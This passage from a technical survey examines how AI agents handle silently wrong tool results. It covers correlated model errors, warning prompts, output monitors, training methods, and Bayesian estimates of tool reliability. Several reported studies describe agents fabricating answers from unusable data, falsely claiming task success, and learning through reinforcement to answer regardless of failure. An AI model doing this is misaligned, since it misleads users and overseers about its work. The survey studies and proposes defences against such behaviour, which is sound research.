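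A broader test gives a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, only 44 percent of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved 24 percent of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, where comparing programs would be most useful.

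### Do language models share their mistakes?

Models also tend to give the same wrong answers to factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. (The 60 percent in the example above was the chance that the second tool is wrong at all.) More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

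A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model alone scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting does not identify which model is right. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

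Statisticians can convert this overlap into a number of independent votes. If $k$ voters have an average correlation of $\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models that acted as judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. For ten other judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the equivalent of 3.5. Using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

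The correlation is higher still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

These figures depend on the models and questions, so none gives a general rate for current agents. They do suggest that an agent should choose a second tool that is likely to fail for different reasons than the first. For example, a calculator is a better check on a model's arithmetic than another model is. Comparing two travel sites is a poor check if both take their hotel prices from the same database.

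### What these checks can't cover

A certificate can't reveal a mistranslation, such as the workshop's missing sales limit, because it covers only the problem the solver received. The agent is more likely to catch a missing limit if it compares the plan with the user's description. But if the agent had invented a limit, the plan would still fit the description and would earn less than it could. Writing the formal problem a second time may expose such a mistake, unless the second version repeats it.

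Many search results have no certificate. A link lets the agent confirm that a web page lists a Lisbon hotel at €140 a night, but not that the hotel still charges that price. "No hotel in Lisbon costs less than €126" is even harder to confirm. Like "no solution" from a logic solver, it rules out every possibility, but a search engine supplies no log showing that it checked them all. The agent could disprove the statement by finding one cheaper room, but it would need a complete and current list of prices to prove it.

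## Do instructions, monitors and training make agents check?

A check can catch errors only if it is run. Developers can ask the agent to check its tools' results, build software that checks them on the agent's behalf, or train the model to treat bad results as suspect.

Each remedy needs two measurements: how far it reduces the adoption of wrong returns, and how much accuracy it costs when the tools are right. Suppose a remedy cuts adoption by $a$ percentage points when the tool is wrong and lowers accuracy by $b$ points when the tool is right. If every avoided error becomes a right answer, the remedy does more good than harm once the share of wrong returns exceeds

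$$p=\frac{b}{a+b}$$

The same calculation gave about 30 percent for the prompt that asked agents to compare search results with their own knowledge. Many studies report only one of the two numbers.

### Warnings and instructions to check

Sun and colleagues warned models in the prompt that the broken calculator "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked them to verify the output. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised accuracy from 46 to 81 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 60 to 84 percent for Command-R+. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 already scored 86 and 93 percent without the warning and gained only two or three points.

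The calculator in that test was always wrong, so distrusting it could only help. Sun and colleagues also mixed 300 wrong outputs with 300 correct ones and had the models accept or reject each. Without a warning, the smaller models mostly erred by accepting wrong outputs. With a warning or a similar hint, they rejected many correct ones instead. The warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 79 to 86 percent when the model answered directly, but lowered it from 70 to 67 percent when the model reasoned first.

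Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. COMPARE tells the agent to weigh a tool's return against its own knowledge and the constraints of the task. VERIFY tells it to check conflicting returns with further tool calls. DISCLOSE tells it to report conflicts and explain the basis for its answer. The table shows the agent's accuracy when returns are correct, and its adoption rate, which is how often it accepts a plausible wrong return.

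| Percent | No instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Search, adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code runner, accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code runner, adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

COMPARE reduced adoption the most for search and summaries, but it also made agents reject correct information. By the formula above, it helps with the sub-agent's summaries only if more than about 31 percent of them are wrong, almost the same threshold as for search. VERIFY did not lower accuracy on average, so by this measure it helps at any error rate, although the extra calls take time and money. For code, both instructions cut adoption by nine or ten points without lowering accuracy, probably because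 a model can redo simple arithmetic itself.

Adoption is the wrong measure for DISCLOSE because an agent that passes on a wrong value still counts as adopting it, even when it gives the clear warning the user needs.

Even with VERIFY, agents adopted 70 percent of the wrong search results. The set-up limited how much checking could help, because searching again could only confirm the wrong answer. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that an ordinary second attempt worked well when the tool was wrong once, but that agents kept adopting wrong answers even after checking when the tool was wrong repeatedly.

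Agents could have exposed the broken code runner by running a program that printed the number 1. The runner altered every number, so it would have returned something else, whereas repeating the original calculation gave the same wrong result. An instruction to verify therefore helps more if the agent chooses a check that can reveal the fault.

### Why did one instruction to check do nothing?

Kraishan told agents to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. The agents were two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, one with reasoning and one without. The instruction made no clear difference to how often they objected to faults. For silent failures, the rate was 60.6 percent without the instruction and 59.6 percent with it. Recovery and false alarms didn't change either.

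Kraishan suggests that the results differ from those of the calculator test because the tasks differ. In the calculator test, a model judged a single number given in the prompt, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice a wrong value partway through a longer task while also carrying out a plan.

The studies also measured different things. Sun and colleagues scored the final answer, and Yang and colleagues counted the wrong values in it. Kraishan counted only the doubts that an agent expressed immediately after the fault, which left out any checking the agent did without mentioning it.

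The wording of the instruction may also matter. A warning that the tool is sometimes wrong gives the agent new information about the tool, while a request to check whether a result is as expected does not. That check can also miss a plausible wrong value, because such a value is usually what the agent expected.

The null result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Agents encountered fewer than a hundred silent failures under each version of the prompt, all from the same 24 tasks. Noise could easily have hidden an improvement of five or ten points, about what VERIFY achieved.

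### Giving the agent a way to report failure

Instructing models to report whether retrieval had worked had a much larger effect. Sethi and colleagues gave models only unusable returns, such as "#Zx!!" in place of a bank balance, and 14.10 percent of the replies were dishonest. When the models had to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, dishonest replies fell to 0.87 percent. Of the 688 replies, 92 improved and one got worse.

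Two other prompts also asked the model to verify that the tool had returned the requested information, but gave it no alternative to answering. When the request to verify replaced the instruction to rely on the tool, 4.5 percent of replies were dishonest, compared with 6.5 percent when the prompt included both. Sethi and colleagues conclude that these prompts fell short because they didn't name a failure state. A model that must answer, and has no approved way to say that it can't, will sometimes base its answer on whatever the tool returned.

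This is plausible, but the winning prompt also listed what counts as a failure, including empty results, blacked-out values, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. The list closely matches the failures in the test, so it may have worked partly as hints. Testing a prompt with the status line but without the list would show how much each part contributes.

The instruction also reduced dishonest replies, though less sharply, when the researchers added it to the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents. The rate fell from 28.3 to 6.1 percent with CrewAI, from 13.4 to 3.6 percent with LlamaIndex and from 12.1 to 5.8 percent with smolagents.

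Ordinary software can search for a fixed line, so a developer could hold back any reply without it. Nearly half of the replies that left out the line contained fabrications, while at least 99.6 percent of those marked FAILED were honest reports. However, the line shows only that the retrieval failed, and some replies contained a false excuse after a correct FAILED line.

The experiment doesn't measure any harm the status line does when tools work, because every return was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The status line is also unlikely to catch an outdated hotel price of €110. That return has the right format and appears to answer the question, so an agent would probably mark it OK.

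Kaynar and colleagues found the same limit with a simpler prompt, which told agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value they hadn't obtained from a tool. In runs with a "permission denied" message, the rate of wrong answers stated as fact fell from 15 to 6 percent. In runs with incomplete data, it rose slightly, from 38 to 40 percent, since an agent that thinks it has all the rows doesn't know there is anything to report.

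Developers can also base instructions on how a tool has performed in the past. In *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade past tool calls on ten yes-or-no questions, some of them about whether the tool had returned what it should. Another model call turned the grades into written guidance for each tool. With this guidance, the average success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 74.4 to 81.8 percent across three benchmarks. Those benchmarks mainly test whether agents choose and call tools properly, so the gain is weak evidence that the guidance helps an agent reject a wrong result.

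### Checking the answer before the user sees it

An agent can ignore an instruction to check its work, but software can block its answer until a check has run. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested this with agents that build objects in computer-aided design software. Agents with a single attempt claimed success in 153 of 156 cases, and in 22 of these the object was valid but failed at least one check of the requirements. When agents had to measure the object before claiming success, such failures fell to five.

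The agents also claimed success less often (81 percent of cases, down from 98 percent), but more of their claims were true (96 percent, up from 64 percent). Some of this improvement may come from the chance to correct mistakes, which agents with a single attempt didn't have.

Kaynar and colleagues built a more general system, called the Monitor, which checks an agent's final answer in four stages. Take their example of an agent that has to add up a company's revenue:

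1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool return. This catches an invented figure.
2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value to check, such as "revenue was strong", the Monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
3. **Recomputation.** Code works out the sum, average or count from the rows the agent retrieved, and rejects an answer that doesn't match. This runs before the grounding stage can reject anything, because a correct total often appears in no single return.
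4. **Drift.** A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question, for instance profit instead of revenue.

After a rejection, the agent receives a correction and may revise its answer once, so a mistaken rejection need not ruin a good answer. An earlier version simply asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of that version's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. Because it performed badly, the researchers moved most of the work into code.

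The Monitor also supervises the agent while it works. After an error appears, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews each step and can advise the agent up to five times per run.

| Runs with faults (%) | No remedy | Honesty prompt | Monitor without drift check | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 45.6 | 44.9 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Wrong answer stated as fact | 17.3 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Honest failure | 37.1 | 41.4 | 31.9 | 33.0 |

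The honesty prompt mostly turned wrong answers into admissions of failure, while the Monitor also produced more right answers. Weak agents gained the most. The share of right answers rose from 19 to 39 percent for the smallest Llama model and from 33 to 55 percent for the larger one. Claude Haiku 4.5 stated wrong answers as fact 6.9 percentage points less often, but its share of right answers also fell by 5.7 points. The supervising model was stronger than any of the agents, so part of the gain may have come from its good advice rather than from checking.

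Most of the system didn't help when data was incomplete. In those runs, wrong answers stated as fact fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent, and without the drift check they didn't fall at all. The supervisor responds only to errors, and a table with missing rows doesn't produce one, so the Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs. The recomputation stage can't detect the missing rows either. If the agent received half the rows and reported $32,000, the code adds up the same half and also gets $32,000.

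Kaynar and colleagues report the Monitor's results only for runs with faults, so how much it hurts performance when tools work is unknown. It probably does some harm, because the recomputation stage rejected some correct answers in tasks that needed a further step, such as converting a total.

### Telling the agent what it can do next

Checking each tool result as it arrives would catch an error before the agent builds on it. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that learns simple rules from runs in which the tools worked. A rule might be that a price is always positive, or that the identifier in a result always matches the one in the request. The software keeps a rule only if it held in every example.

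When a return breaks a rule, the software leaves the return unchanged and attaches a note. The note identifies the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover, including the original one. The agent can ignore the note. This check doesn't require a language model.

The main test used 80 difficult tasks from ToolMaze, all with silent failures, and four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The agents completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9 percent) without notes and 90 (28.1 percent) with them. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, improved from 5 to 20 completed tasks out of 80. In a separate test with two of the models, notes still helped when the models could reason at length before acting.

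The researchers then varied the note to see which part mattered. Across 114 pairs of runs, a note without the list of tools did no better than no note. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. A note that named the exact rule the return had broken did no better than a general caution, although the test could have missed a difference of nearly 18 points.

This fits two earlier findings. Kraishan's agents recovered about as often whether or not they objected to a fault, and agents in *PlanBench-XL* often overlooked useful tools they had already found. Unlike a warning, a list of alternatives gives the agent a next step.

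Such a list would be of little use to an agent with no alternative tools, such as one with only one source of hotel prices. ToolMaze lists which tools can replace one another, and Panthi and Abdelfattah used that information. A company would have to compile the list itself.

The monitor's notes also helped only when the fault interfered with the task. In a simulated shop, a false order status stopped most agents, and the notes raised completion from 6 to 20 of 50 tasks. Order totals that didn't add up interfered less, and agents completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the notes.

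Unlike most studies of remedies, this one measured the cost when tools work. Agents completed 74 of 114 fault-free runs both with and without the monitor. That average hides five runs that the monitor rescued and five that it spoiled. The uncertainty matters for a developer whose tools rarely fail. If the true cost is 5.3 points and the true benefit 11.3, the unfavourable ends of the two confidence intervals, then

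$$p=\frac{5.3}{5.3+11.3}\approx 32\%$$

of tasks would need a fault before the monitor did more good than harm. At the measured averages, the cost is zero and the monitor never does net harm.

Detection is the weaker part of the system. In a harder test, the researchers derived faults from reports of real incidents, and whoever wrote the faults hadn't seen the kinds of rule the monitor could learn. The monitor flagged only about 46 percent of them. It caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text, and task completion didn't improve. A rule can catch a hotel price of −€110, for example, but not a price of €110 that should be €140.

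In a comparison on another 80 tasks, though, the notes added only 7 percent to the cost of running the agents and raised task completion by 15 percentage points. A second language model that reviewed each call before it ran added 498 percent to the cost and raised completion by 3.75 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The reviewer was an adaptation of another team's method, so a better-tuned version might do better.

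*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes software that chooses a remedy for each type of failure. It repeats a call after a timeout, fetches new evidence when the old evidence is stale and cross-checks sources that disagree. When limited to one recovery attempt, it completed 94.0 percent of tasks, compared with 85.3 percent for retrying and 88.2 percent for starting the plan again. The 100 tasks used predictable tools and predefined classes of failure, which made failures much easier to diagnose than they would be in a live system.

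### Can training teach a model to doubt its tools?

Yang and colleagues used several common methods to train three open models on factual questions with made-up search results, some correct and some corrupted. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good examples, which here included some that resist a wrong search result. In preference training, it sees two responses to the same wrong result and learns to favour the one that resists it. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for each right answer, whether or not the search result was correct.

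Each cell shows accuracy with correct search results, followed by adoption of plausible wrong ones.

| Accuracy / adoption (%) | Before training | Fine-tuning with resistance | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 78.6 | 91.1 / 78.4 | 92.1 / 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5 / 68.8 | 85.6 / 78.6 | 93.8 / 67.4 | 94.7 / 71.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5 / 67.2 | 91.9 / 71.6 | 95.2 / 66.1 | 95.5 / 68.1 |

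Fine-tuning on examples of resistance made two of the models worse on both measures. Reinforcement learning mostly preserved accuracy, but it lowered adoption only for Qwen3-30B. Only preference training reduced adoption in all three models, by 1.1 to 4.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy in each. By the formula above, the benefit outweighs the loss only if between 21 and 33 percent of search results are wrong. The VERIFY prompt reduced adoption more on average without any training, though on a partly different set of models.

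The researchers also tried three versions of distillation, in which a model generates responses and learns from a teacher model's judgement of them. With all three, the trained models adopted more wrong returns and became less accurate.

These results were probably poor partly because the wrong returns in the evaluation looked just like correct ones, so training could make a model trust the tool more or less overall but couldn't teach it to tell which returns were wrong. Better results might need training data in which wrong returns contain clues, such as an old date or a conflict between sources. Larger training runs might also help, since Yang and colleagues tested the methods only at modest scale.

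Steering changes a model's internal activations as it writes, without retraining it. Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations after wrong and correct code results. They then added a multiple of that difference to the model's activations as it worked on 100 new problems. Low-strength steering led Qwen3-30B to adopt fewer wrong results and give more right answers, with no loss of accuracy when the code runner worked.

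The other two models adopted fewer wrong results but without a similar gain in accuracy. They seem to have replaced many of the code runner's errors with their own, which violates the formula's assumption that every avoided error becomes a right answer. At the highest strength, all three models also became less accurate when the code runner's results were correct.

### Does learning to handle error messages help with silent failures?

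Training has worked far better for failures that the tool reports. *PALADIN* (2025) trained agents on examples of recovery from execution errors. According to Kraishan's summary, the trained agents recovered from 89.86 percent of failures, compared with 23.75 percent for untrained agents. Part of the improvement may come from the examples of past recoveries that PALADIN looks up while the agent works.

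An error message shows the agent that something went wrong and often what, so the agent only has to learn how to respond. When a tool instead returns a plausible wrong value, the agent must first notice the fault, which is the hardest part, and agents in the ToolMaze tests recovered much less often. Success with error messages is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cope with silent failures.

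Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that an agent will respond sensibly even to an error message. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found that agents fine-tuned on examples could receive a fatal error and give an unsupported answer as if the tool had returned a normal value. Reinforcement learning taught other agents to answer no matter what, because the rewards were designed as if every task had a solution. Rewarding honest refusal would remove that incentive.

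Random errors during training don't reliably help either. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools randomly report that they were unavailable. The trained agents tolerated low error rates, but their performance dropped noticeably when 10 percent of calls failed.

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) teaches recovery more deliberately, by simulating errors during reinforcement learning. It does this because a model's mistakes change as it improves, so a fixed set of examples stops matching them. It targets execution errors such as timeouts and invalid parameters.

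*ReGRPO* (2026) comes closer to addressing silent failures. In one example, an agent crops the wrong part of a receipt, so the text reader returns nothing. The training data pair each such near miss with a diagnosis and a corrected action. However, an empty return is easier to notice than a wrong total.

Some evidence suggests that training under imperfect conditions needn't reduce accuracy when the tools work. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), agents trained with ambiguous instructions and imperfect tool feedback did better than conventionally trained agents on noisy tests, and they also improved on standard tests without noise. The tests scored whole tasks, so they don't show whether the agents became better at rejecting wrong tool results.

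*AgentRobustBench* (2026) directly measured how far such training carries over to a new kind of disturbance. It trained small Qwen models with altered observations and actions, then tested them with altered rewards. Accuracy on that test was 18.8 percent after training without disturbances, 23.0 percent after training with altered observations and actions, and 30.3 percent when the training also included altered rewards. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding altered rewards to the training. Accuracy on undisturbed tasks stayed between about 62 and 65 percent throughout.

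If the same holds for tool failures, training on error messages would help somewhat with silent failures, but much less than training on silent failures would. None of these projects tests that directly. A direct test would require training an agent only on error messages, then counting how many plausible wrong values it adopts and how many correct ones it rejects.

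## How should an agent represent its trust in each tool?

Most of the prompts and training methods researchers have tried raised or lowered models' trust in a tool regardless of what it returned. To decide which outputs to doubt, an agent needs an estimate of how likely each one is to be wrong.

Researchers who study human operators call the goal appropriate reliance. Lee and See point out that people rely on trust when a machine is too complex to understand completely. Their trust should therefore match what the machine can do. Lee and See distinguish three aspects of that match. Calibration is whether trust agrees with capability, resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function and a particular moment. The crew of the Royal Majesty trusted a malfunctioning navigation system as if it were working, so their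 trust lacked specificity.

For an AI agent, trust can be a number: the probability that this tool's return is wrong for this kind of input.

### Why isn't one score per tool enough?

Suppose the workshop's agent enters suppliers' invoices into the accounts. It reads each total from the scanned page and also calls a text-reading tool. On its own, the agent gets 90 percent of totals right on every kind of invoice. The tool gets 95 percent right on printed invoices but only 70 percent on handwritten ones.

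If four fifths of the invoices are printed, the tool's overall accuracy is 90 percent, the same as the agent's, so a single overall score would not distinguish them. Always following either one gives 900 correct totals per 1,000 invoices. Following the tool on printed invoices and the agent on handwritten ones gives 760 + 180 = 940.

A real tool's score can vary widely with its setting and the type of task. In *RSure-Agent*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored the tools of an agent that analyses satellite images, separately for each tool setting and type of task. One tool's object-detection setting scored 0.93 on counting tasks and 0.80 on tasks that asked whether something was present. Its change-detection setting scored 0.32 on tasks about changes between two images.

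### Who is right when the agent and the tool disagree?

The agent reads €480 on an invoice and the tool returns €430. To work out which is more likely to be right, assume that the two make their errors independently and never make the same wrong reading. Out of 1,000 invoices of each kind, we would expect:

| | Printed (tool 95% reliable) | Handwritten (tool 70% reliable) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, so they agree | 855 | 630 |
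| Only the tool right | 95 | 70 |
| Only the agent right | 45 | 270 |
| Neither right | 5 | 30 |
| Total disagreements | 145 | 370 |

On a printed invoice, the tool is right in 95 of the 145 disagreements, a probability of 0.66. The agent is right with probability 0.31, and neither is right with probability 0.03. On a handwritten invoice, the figures are 0.19 for the tool, 0.73 for the agent and 0.08 for neither. If the agent is right with probability $a$ and the tool with probability $t$, then

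$$P(\text{tool right}\mid\text{disagree})=\frac{t(1-a)}{1-at}$$

The denominator is the chance of a disagreement, since the two agree only when both are right.

A tool that is right 95 percent of the time is therefore right in only about two thirds of its disagreements with this agent. Most of its correct readings are on invoices that the agent also reads correctly, so they cause no disagreement. Under these assumptions, the agent should side with whichever is more reliable on that kind of input, but with much less than 95 percent confidence.

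Lee and See note that reliance is often a matter of degree. At 0.66, the agent could enter €430 and flag the invoice for human review. If the agent has no answer of its own to compare with the tool's, as with the Lisbon hotel price, the probability that the tool's output is right is $t$.

### Learning a tool's reliability from its record

The agent can estimate $t$ from past calls. In the simplest Bayesian method, it starts with a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ calls, its belief about the tool's reliability is a Beta distribution:

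$$\text{Beta}(s+1,\;n-s+1),\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

With a uniform prior, 18 successes in 20 calls give a Beta(19,3) distribution for the tool's reliability, with a mean of 19/22, or 0.86. There is a 95 percent chance that the true reliability is between about 0.70 and 0.97. With 180 successes in 200 calls, the mean is 0.90 and the range narrows to about 0.85 to 0.93.

With only 20 calls, the choice of prior can determine whether an agent trusts a tool over its own answer. The uniform prior rates a new tool at 0.50, which is far too low for a calculator. If similar tools have usually been about 95 percent reliable, the agent might start from Beta(19,1) instead. After 18 successes in 20 calls, that prior gives Beta(37,3), with a mean of 0.93, compared with 0.86 under the uniform prior. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time, it would keep its own answer in a disagreement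 under the uniform prior but accept the tool's under Beta(19,1).

Liu and colleagues used the formula with the uniform prior. They had GPT-4o attempt 1,200 tasks with satellite images, which produced 10,795 tool calls. A call counted as a success if it ran normally, had a valid format and belonged to a task with a correct final answer. Every call in a failed task therefore counted as a failure, so the 0.32 for change detection may partly reflect how hard those tasks were for GPT-4o. An entry needed at least eight calls, and the agent made about nine calls per task, so an entry could be based on only a few tasks. When a detailed entry had too few calls, the system used a broader one for the same tool, and if that also had too few, it used no score.

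A second copy of the agent's model then checked each tool result against the image and the tool's intermediate output, such as the outline of each object it had counted. This verifier had instructions to check more strictly when the score was low. With GPT-5, verification without the scores raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points on four measures across three benchmarks. Adding the scores raised it by another 1.1 to 3.1 points. All four measures improved with the scores, but the evidence is modest because the gain on the smallest benchmark was about three of 248 tasks.

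Other systems record how well agents recover from a tool's errors, or how the tools differ. For each combination of tool and error type, *Bench2Robust* (2026) keeps a Beta distribution for the chance that the whole task still succeeds after the error, and it puts the averages in the agent's prompt. A low average means that the error is hard to recover from, not that it is common. Its estimates of what happens after an agent switches from one tool to another rest on only 6 to 20 cases. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) has a model review past runs and describe in words what distinguishes each search tool from the others.

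### When is a check worth its cost?

Let $p$ be the probability that a return is wrong, $d$ the share of wrong returns that a check detects, $L$ the loss the agent can avoid by detecting one, and $c$ the cost of the check. Without the check, errors cost $pL$ on average. With it, they cost $p(1-d)L$, plus $c$ for the check itself. The agent should therefore check when

$$p\,d\,L>c$$

Suppose the agent is about to book a Lisbon room that the traveller can't cancel. There is a 10 percent chance that the price is wrong, and a wrong price would cost the traveller €100. If phoning the hotel detects 90 percent of wrong prices, the call saves €9 on average. Checking a second travel site that takes its prices from the same database might detect 5 percent, which saves only €0.50. If the traveller just wants a rough idea of the price and a mistake would cost €5, even the phone call saves only €0.45.

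The loss has to be avoidable. If the traveller must go to Lisbon and every other hotel costs more, learning the true price in advance saves little.

The rule also leaves out false alarms. If the check wrongly rejects a share $f$ of correct returns, and each mistake costs $K$, the condition becomes

$$p\,d\,L>c+(1-p)\,f\,K$$

Suppose the hotel's receptionist wrongly disputes 5 percent of correct prices, and each false alarm costs €20. When 10 percent of prices are wrong, false alarms cost an average of €0.90 per call, and calling is still worthwhile. When only 1 percent are wrong, catching wrong prices saves an average of €0.90 per call, but false alarms cost €0.99, so the agent shouldn't call even if the call itself is free.

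*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) presents software that makes such decisions for programs written by language models. The software keeps updating the probability $b$ that a program is correct. It can consult lightweight critics, such as a syntax checker, a few public tests or a small language model, or run a full test, which takes more resources. It learns from programs with known results how often each critic passes correct programs and how often it passes faulty ones.

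Suppose the agent gives a program a probability $b$ = 0.5 of being correct, and a critic passes 90 percent of correct programs and 30 percent of faulty ones. If the program passes, $b$ rises to 0.75. A pass from a second critic with the same rates would raise it to 0.90, provided the critics' errors are independent. The syntax checker's result often barely changed $b$, because most models wrote valid code whether or not it solved the problem. If a correct program is worth $R$ and the full test uses resources worth $C$, running the test is worthwhile when $bR>C$.

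Papamarkou and colleagues compared this Bayesian method with simpler rules, using six models and nine coding benchmarks. The Bayesian method did best when the full test cost about as much as a correct program was worth, or more. When the test cost between a tenth of that value and the full value, running it only on programs that passed the public tests usually worked as well. When it cost less than a tenth, running it every time worked best. An agent therefore has little need for elaborate estimates of trust when its checks are reliable and cost little compared with the value of a correct result.

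A smaller experiment compared two ways of ranking one model's programs by how likely each was to be wrong. On hard problems, the Bayesian probability scored 0.91 and the plain share of passed checks scored 0.75 (higher is better). On medium problems, the plain share did slightly better, at 0.84 compared with 0.82.

Average outcomes are a poor guide when an action can't be undone. If a payment tool times out, the payment may or may not have gone through. Even if there is a 95 percent chance that it failed, trying again risks paying twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities to choose among permitted actions but not to decide what is permitted. If an action could cause a new violation, such as a duplicate payment, in even one situation that still fits the evidence, the software blocks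 it, however unlikely that situation is. Two local models completed 30 of 58 test cases with a planner's advice on the next step and 9 of 58 with the same evidence but no advice.

### What could make these estimates wrong?

The invoice calculation assumed independent errors, but a smudge can mislead both the agent and the tool, just as two tools can make the same mistake. The agent therefore needs a record of how often it and the tool each fail, and how often they fail together.

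An update can also make a tool's record out of date. Suppose a tool was right in 180 of 200 calls, and an update then makes it right only half the time. After 20 more calls, with ten successes, the formula still gives 0.86. One remedy is to shrink the weight of all past calls by 5 percent at each new call, so that the record holds the equivalent of about 20 calls. The estimate then falls to about 0.63. However, with so short a record, the agent can never narrow its estimate much further than the range of 0.70 to 0.97 above. If the tool reports its version number, the agent can instead start a new record when the number changes.

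Agents also get feedback only on the tools they use. *RATED* (2026) treats the choice of tool as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees only the result of the option it picked. If an agent drops a tool after a few bad calls and the developer later fixes it, the agent won't find out unless it occasionally tries the tool again.

The main difficulty in estimating a tool's error rate is that the agent rarely learns whether a return was right. If it records every return that causes no trouble as a success, it will count unnoticed errors as successes. In Kraishan's experiment, the fault itself led agents to notice roughly 44 percent of silent failures. If a tool is silently wrong 10 percent of the time, an agent with that detection rate would record an error rate of about 4 percent. More calls would make it more confident in this estimate without correcting it. If the agent instead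 checks only suspicious returns and treats their error rate as the tool's overall rate, it will overestimate how often the tool is wrong. An unbiased estimate requires checking a random sample of calls, including some that look ordinary, and these checks take a lot of work.

Results from the satellite-image agents, whose tools nobody had tampered with, show how much such audits might find. Liu and colleagues compared 1,229 runs with expert reference solutions. Depending on the benchmark, 23 to 41 percent of the tasks that relied on tool results contained at least one wrong result from a call that reported no error. In 82 to 93 percent of those tasks, the agent carried such an error into a wrong final answer. Image analysis is harder than looking up a bank balance, so these rates don't apply to tools in general.

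### Do tools make agents too sure of their answers?

Language models can state their confidence in an answer, and access to a tool changes that confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. They compared its confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions, where confidence would ideally be close to zero.

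| Mean confidence in wrong answers (%) | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, search | 87.9 | 90.1 | 94.8 |
| Questions with linked facts, search | 85.9 | 91.1 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2024 maths problems, code | 96.8 | 91.5 | 86.8 |
| AIME 2025 maths problems, code | 96.8 | 90.4 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 problems, code | 97.1 | 91.3 | 89.0 |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers and code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something. The model may then treat any text it finds as a sign that it has found the answer.

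The explanation fits the difference between signalled and silent failures, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of that difference. The search questions were about facts and the code questions were about maths, so the type of question changed along with the tool. The model also started almost certain of its wrong maths answers, which left little room for its confidence to rise. After training with code, it was still 87 to 89 percent confident in its wrong answers.

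The researchers then trained models to state more accurate confidence. An obvious method is to reward a correct answer with 1 and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence $q$, a number from 0 to 1. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right and honestly states $q=p$, its expected reward is $p^2$. On a hard question, raising the chance of a right answer from zero to 10 percent then earns only 0.01, so improving its answers adds little reward. With this method, the 3-billion-parameter model learned to give wrong answers with low stated confidence, and its accuracy on factual questions was 22 percent, compared with 43 percent after ordinary training.

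Their own reward keeps right and wrong answers apart:

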